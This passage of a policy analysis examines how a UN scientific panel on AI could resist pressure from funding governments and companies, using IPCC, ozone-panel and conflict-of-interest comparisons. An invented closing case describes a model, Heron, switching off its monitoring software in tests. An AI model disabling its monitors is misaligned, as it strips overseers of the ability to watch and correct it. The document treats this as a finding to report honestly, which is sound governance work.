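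The protection would still depend on who sat on the council. The bloc of developing countries that Oweke represented has 134 of the UN's 193 members. With the same share of the council, it would hold about 28 of the 40 seats, one more than it would need to rewrite any sentence. The bloc would probably not vote together often, since developing countries were on both sides of the dispute in Berlin.

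A larger gap in the proposal is that the council must also approve the finished report by a two-thirds vote. Fourteen states could not delete a sentence themselves, but they could threaten to block the whole report unless the experts deleted that sentence. This is harder than objecting alone in an IPCC session, because 14 governments would have to coordinate. The UN could close the gap by publishing the experts' text even if the vote failed, with a note that the council had not endorsed it.

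The experts would also have to reach consensus among themselves, so a government with influence over one of them might achieve more than it could with a dozen allies on the council. Morse and colleagues partly deal with this by asking the experts to include all credible positions. The others could then print a dissenter's view next to the finding instead of dropping the finding.

No scientific assessment has tested this arrangement. Morse and colleagues cite the UN's civil aviation agency, which has a council of 36 states, and the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose board of 35 approves updates to safety standards. Governments are entitled to vote on safety standards because these are rules, but whether an AI model deceives its testers is a question of fact, which 27 governments can get wrong.

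The proposal would restore some of the endorsement that is lost when authors control the report, but it would slow the panel somewhat. Morse and colleagues want the council to meet three times a year, so a finished report could wait four months for a vote. At the rates the UN panel cites, the length of the software tasks that AI systems can complete would grow by 50% to 100% in that time.

The UN panel could adopt the dissenting footnotes but not the votes. Governments would then have a visible place to object, and one that chose not to use it would look less convincing if it later rejected the report. Some governments might object to every sentence about their own companies, so the panel should require a reason for each footnote and print long ones in an annex.

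### Whether the ozone panels show that approval is unnecessary

Under the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, governments review their controls at least every four years using reports from expert panels. The panels cover the atmosphere, the effects of ozone loss, and the available technology and its costs. Governments nominate many of the experts and can ask for particular studies, but they do not approve the summaries line by line. They then negotiate what to do in separate documents.

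The original treaty required industrialised countries only to halve their use of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans. In 1989 the panels' first assessments showed that these cuts would not stop ozone-destroying chlorine from building up in the atmosphere. Governments responded in 1990 by agreeing to end CFC production in industrialised countries by 2000, and two years later they moved the date to 1996.

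But ozone was an easier problem than climate change. A small number of companies made most of the CFCs, and some could profit from selling substitutes. The chemicals were a minor part of any country's economy, and an international fund helped developing countries pay for the change. Oil exporters have far more at stake in the wording of a climate report than most countries had in the wording of an ozone report. So although the ozone panels show that advice can influence governments without their approving its text, they don't show that the IPCC would have had as much influence if it had worked this way.

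The ozone panels met resistance when their advice affected particular industries. Some governments, including the United States, wanted exemptions so that farmers could keep using the pesticide methyl bromide. An expert committee judged how much each country needed. Although the experts controlled their own reports, governments disputed the committee's recommendations and revised its working procedures in 2004.

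Advanced AI, like ozone-depleting chemicals, has few leading producers. But AI developers have no harmless substitute to sell in place of their most capable models, and the US and Chinese governments both regard AI as strategically important. An AI panel also can't measure AI from a distance the way scientists can measure banned gases. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one such gas, CFC-11, had been rising for several years. Data from monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan, which scientists could collect without China's permission, helped trace much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions then fell.

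A law requiring companies to report serious incidents would be a partial replacement. When the UN Scientific Panel on AI published its September brief, panel member Qinghua Lu named incident reporting among the practices that AI could adapt from aviation, medicine and cybersecurity. A legal duty would make it harder for a company to keep an incident to itself, but a government that received the reports could still withhold them from the panel.

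### What declarations of interest can catch

An expert may soften a finding that would hurt their employer or investments. Declarations of interest are meant to catch this, but how well they work depends on who can read them and what the body does with them. Tucker and colleagues compare disclosure at three bodies, of which the European Medicines Agency is the most open. The bodies also differ in when they exclude an expert.

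| Body | Who can see the interests | What happens when there is a conflict |
|---|---|---|
| European Medicines Agency | Anyone, in a searchable database | The agency bars current drug-company employees from its scientific committees and restricts people with lesser interests |
| WHO | WHO discloses interests ahead of meetings and reports | Staff may exclude the expert from some discussions or from all of them |
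| IPCC | A standing committee, in confidence | The IPCC may keep the expert if their contribution is unique and it can manage the conflict |

If the UN panel followed the medicines agency's rule and barred current employees of AI companies, it would lose at least the four members who work for large US technology companies, a tenth of the total. These members may know better than most how developers test their systems. But Oweke notes that some of these companies face accusations of suppressing their employees' unfavourable research, so the members may not be free to share what they know. Partial exclusion, as at WHO, seems to suit the panel better. A member could explain how their employer runs its tests, then leave the room while others judge its model.

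Morse and colleagues would exclude well-paid consultants and current employees of companies and governments from the main committee, but would allow up to three experts with industry ties in each of four working groups. The rule would not cover former employees, so an official could become eligible by resigning shortly before applying. A strict reading might also exclude professors at state universities, who in many countries are government employees.

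The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, rejects rigid rules in its *IAP Policy on Conflicts of Interest* (2026), reasoning that an unacceptable conflict on one panel may be valuable experience on another. It asks the nominating academy to consider a four-question checklist, and plans to ask candidates to sign a statement that they have no unacceptable conflicts. This takes little time, but academies don't have to return the checklist, and an academy that wants its candidate chosen has a reason to be lenient. The checklist covers whether candidates have taken positions that cast doubt on their respect for other views, but the signed statement leaves out bias because the partnership considers it too subjective to judge.

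None of the four questions mentions the candidate's government. Conflict-of-interest policies developed mostly to deal with industry, and they are weaker against pressure from states. A form can reveal a state research grant or shares in a company, but a member who fears for a visa or a relative's job is unlikely to write that down. Public declarations could also show a hostile ministry which grant to threaten. An AI panel should publish its members' employers and main funders, including state ones, but keep details about their families confidential.

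Governments will probably accept rules about industry more readily than rules about themselves. According to Oweke, negotiators widely agreed on protecting the UN panel from large technology companies, but not on making it independent of governments.

### Formal independence and actual independence

Rules may protect an organisation less than they appear to. In *Beyond Institutional Design*, Lall compared the autonomy of 53 international organisations on paper and in practice, and examined whether either was related to their performance.

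Lall measured actual autonomy partly by surveying the organisations' heads between 2013 and 2015. He asked whether permanent staff proposed policies, drafted the budget and prepared the governing body's agenda, and whether governments decided by majority vote or needed unanimity. He added two measures of non-governmental income. He scored formal autonomy on the same six points using each organisation's founding documents and rules. He measured performance using ratings by the British, Australian, Danish, Dutch and Swedish governments. Most of these ratings covered results, cost-effectiveness and responsiveness to the people affected.

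Four of the five governments gave better ratings to organisations with more actual autonomy, while the Danish ratings showed no clear link. When the ratings from all five were averaged, each additional point of actual autonomy, out of six, was associated with a score about 0.11 higher on a scale from 0 to 1. Formal autonomy was not clearly related to any of the ratings and was only modestly correlated with actual autonomy.

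Lall illustrates the difference with two UN agencies that work on hunger and had about 4,000 staff each. Under the rules of the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), its head proposes the programme and budget, and governments decide most matters by majority vote. In practice, committees of government delegates propose the main policies, and governments almost always decide by consensus. The World Food Programme has similar rules but follows them more closely, and governments there often vote on sensitive matters. Among 50 organisations that the British or Australian government had rated, the World Food Programme ranked eighth and the FAO fifth from the bottom.

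The FAO's experience points to a risk in the Oxford proposal, which Lall helped to write. The proposed council would aim for consensus and vote only if necessary. If members got out of the habit of voting, each would regain the veto that the 27-vote rule takes away.

These results don't show that autonomy makes scientific advice more accurate. Most of the organisations work in fields such as development, health and humanitarian aid, and donors rated their work as a whole. Donors may also favour organisations that suit them, although their ratings agreed moderately well with each other and with surveys that included people in developing countries. Good performance may lead to autonomy rather than result from it. Lall tested for this using the technical complexity of each organisation's work and still found a link, but the test assumes that complexity affects performance only through autonomy,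 which he says he cannot verify.

In *Making International Institutions Work*, Lall (2023) extended the research to 54 institutions. He attributes actual autonomy to working partnerships with groups outside national governments and to tasks that governments find hard to monitor. An AI panel could partner with universities and independent testing groups, which might protest if a government interfered. The second source is harder to recommend, because if governments can't easily see what a panel is doing, the public probably can't either. A panel that published its deliberations would lose some of this protection.

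### Pooled money, fixed terms and a separate secretariat

Tucker and colleagues suggest funding the UN panel from ring-fenced or pooled contributions, so that no government's donation is tied to a particular piece of work. A donor could then no longer cancel a study it disliked while still funding the rest, but it could leave the pool. The IPCC has a common budget, but its members failed to approve one in October 2026 because approval requires consensus.

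A panel would be safer if donors also committed their money several years ahead and none could provide more than a tenth of the panel's income. If four donors pay equal shares, the panel loses 25% of its income when one leaves. With a 10% limit it would lose at most 10%, but it would need at least ten donors and might have to refuse money. If the other donors gave $9 million, the panel could accept only $1 million from the largest, even if that donor had offered $5 million. Donors like to show voters what their money bought, so some might give less to a shared fund.

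Fixed terms protect experts from dismissal in the middle of a report. A single non-renewable term protects them more, because they have no reappointment to lose. Robert Watson lost the IPCC chair when his first term ended, but under such a rule he would have left then anyway. The drawback is that the panel loses experienced people and can't easily replace a poor member early. Morse and colleagues propose renewable two-year terms for their experts, with the council approving the list. This would let states punish or reward the experts every two years.

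The UN panel's three-year terms all end on the same day in February 2029, so the next Secretary-General could propose 40 new members at once. If about 13 seats came up each year instead, no single round could replace a majority. The panel already has a useful safeguard in that members elect their own leaders. According to the United Nations, they elected Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, so a government can't defeat a co-chair by campaigning among other states, as the US reportedly did against Watson. A government could still offer members jobs for when their terms end.

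Tucker and colleagues also want a "clear firewall" between the UN panel's scientific work and its secretariat. This would make it harder for an official who wants to promote a policy or please a donor to influence a draft. The panel would need its own budget for staff who answered to the co-chairs. Setting this up would be slow, and the members need help now. Oweke describes them as meeting mostly online and largely unfamiliar with UN procedure. Staff might also be thinking about their next job in the UN system, so the separation would work better with long contracts.

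### What a panel should publish, and when

If a panel announces its release dates in advance, a government can't delay a report without anyone noticing. The UN panel has a deadline for its annual report, which it must present at the Global Dialogue. It could also announce a date for each thematic brief when it starts work on it. A government could still hold back test results until the date had passed, but the panel could then publish on time and list what it had asked for and not received. The drawback is that some reports would have gaps that another month might have filled.

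A log of government comments would reveal requests made in private. The IPCC publishes comments on its drafts, but a log would also need to include calls, meetings and messages to the secretariat about a report's content. Readers would then learn more from an absence of reported pressure. In the earlier example, a year without disclosures lowered the chance of hidden pressure only from 20% to 16%, because a quarter of cases became public. If a log made three-quarters of cases public, the same year would lower it to about 6%.

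A public log of officials' comments to the panel works only if staff and members write down what they hear, and officials can evade it by calling a member at home. The log could also discourage useful comments, because a security agency may be willing to explain a weakness in a model but not to have the explanation published. In such cases the panel could record the date, the agency and the subject, and release the details later.

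Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to publish records of its deliberations, present competing scientific views and state how confident it is in each. This would expose a minority that had forced a vague compromise, but it would also show governments which of their citizens had argued for an unwelcome finding. The panel could reduce that risk by publishing the arguments and the number of members on each side, and naming only those members who chose to sign. Governments would still quote the dissenters, but readers could see that, say, only two of 40 members had disagreed.

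A revision record protects findings after publication. The UN panel could start one with its September brief, which it released as an "advance unedited version". If a final version follows, the panel should keep both online and explain every substantive change. In the brief, the panel separates what the Hugging Face incident showed from what more capable agents might do, and it does not predict a severe loss of control. This separation also helps with revisions, because a government that persuades the panel to change a forecast has not given it a reason to change its account of the incident. A revision record requires little besides staff time, but it can't show what governments got removed before the first version was published.

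Governments can also pay two separate bodies to assess the same question, so that suppressing a finding in one is not enough to hide it. In the earlier example, a body suppressed half its warnings, so there was still a 20% chance of high risk when it gave no warning. If a second body is under equal but independent pressure and neither warns, the chance falls to about 13%.

The UN panel and the International AI Safety Report are not fully separate, because they share a chair. Morse and colleagues suggested having the UK's AI institute help lead the UN panel's work on risk, and perhaps merging the two reports. That would save effort, but one government could then influence both. To guard against this, the two bodies should have different chairs, donors and secretariats. Separation would mean more work for a small number of experts, and governments could quote whichever report they preferred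 when the two disagreed.

Another reason to keep two bodies is the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 argument that no single assessment could be inclusive, fast and rigorous enough for everyone. Carnegie suggested that the UN run a process with deep government involvement, like the IPCC's, alongside other efforts. Governments did not give the UN panel such a process, so neither AI body offers the government endorsement that Carnegie wanted from the UN.

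### An invented request from a funder

The following case is invented. An AI panel reports that a model called Heron switched off the software monitoring it in 12 of 100 tests run by independent testers. A company in Norland makes Heron, and Norland's government pays 30% of the panel's budget. Two weeks after publication, a Norland official phones the head of the secretariat and asks for more balanced wording. He says that some of the tests were faulty and that the company has since released a safer version. He also mentions that Norland will soon decide whether to renew its grant.

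Suppose the panel has none of these safeguards. The head of the secretariat thinks there is a one-in-five chance that Norland will stop paying, an expected loss of 6% of the budget. She sends the chair the new wording as an editorial suggestion, without mentioning the grant. The chair is busy and agrees that 100 tests are not many. Staff replace the sentence online with one saying that the model "sometimes interacted with monitoring tools in unexpected ways". They add no note about the change, and nobody asks which tests were faulty. A minister in another country who reads the report the following week does not learn that Heron disabled its monitoring.

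With the safeguards, the head of the secretariat has no authority over the text. She logs the call, including the remark about the grant, and asks the official to send his evidence through the panel's error procedure. Norland has committed its money for three years and pays at most 10% of the budget, so the panel loses no funding this year by refusing the request.

Norland sends the test records. Two reviewers with no ties to Norland or the company find that the monitoring software had crashed on its own in three of the 12 cases. The panel excludes those tests, which changes the result from 12 of 100 to 9 of 97. It publishes a dated correction next to the old version, credits Norland with finding the error, and keeps the statement that Heron switched off its monitoring. It treats the newer version of Heron as a separate question and asks the company to let independent testers examine it.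 Two members think the tests were too artificial to reveal much about ordinary use, and the panel publishes their reasons. A second body, with different funders and a different chair, reviews the same records.

This takes three weeks instead of an afternoon, and Norland's ministry is annoyed that its phone call appears in a public log. But the panel has corrected an error it would otherwise have missed, and other governments can see which part of the request the panel accepted.

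Norland can still put pressure on the panel through the company. Before the next report, the ministry advises the company not to let outsiders test its new model, citing a national security concern that may be partly valid. The log doesn't record this advice because nobody contacted the panel. Members who live in Norland also still need jobs and research grants there, and may write more cautiously next time without telling anyone why. The panel can't make the company cooperate, but it can name the model it couldn't assess and state who refused access, so that readers don't take the missing finding as a sign that the model is safe.
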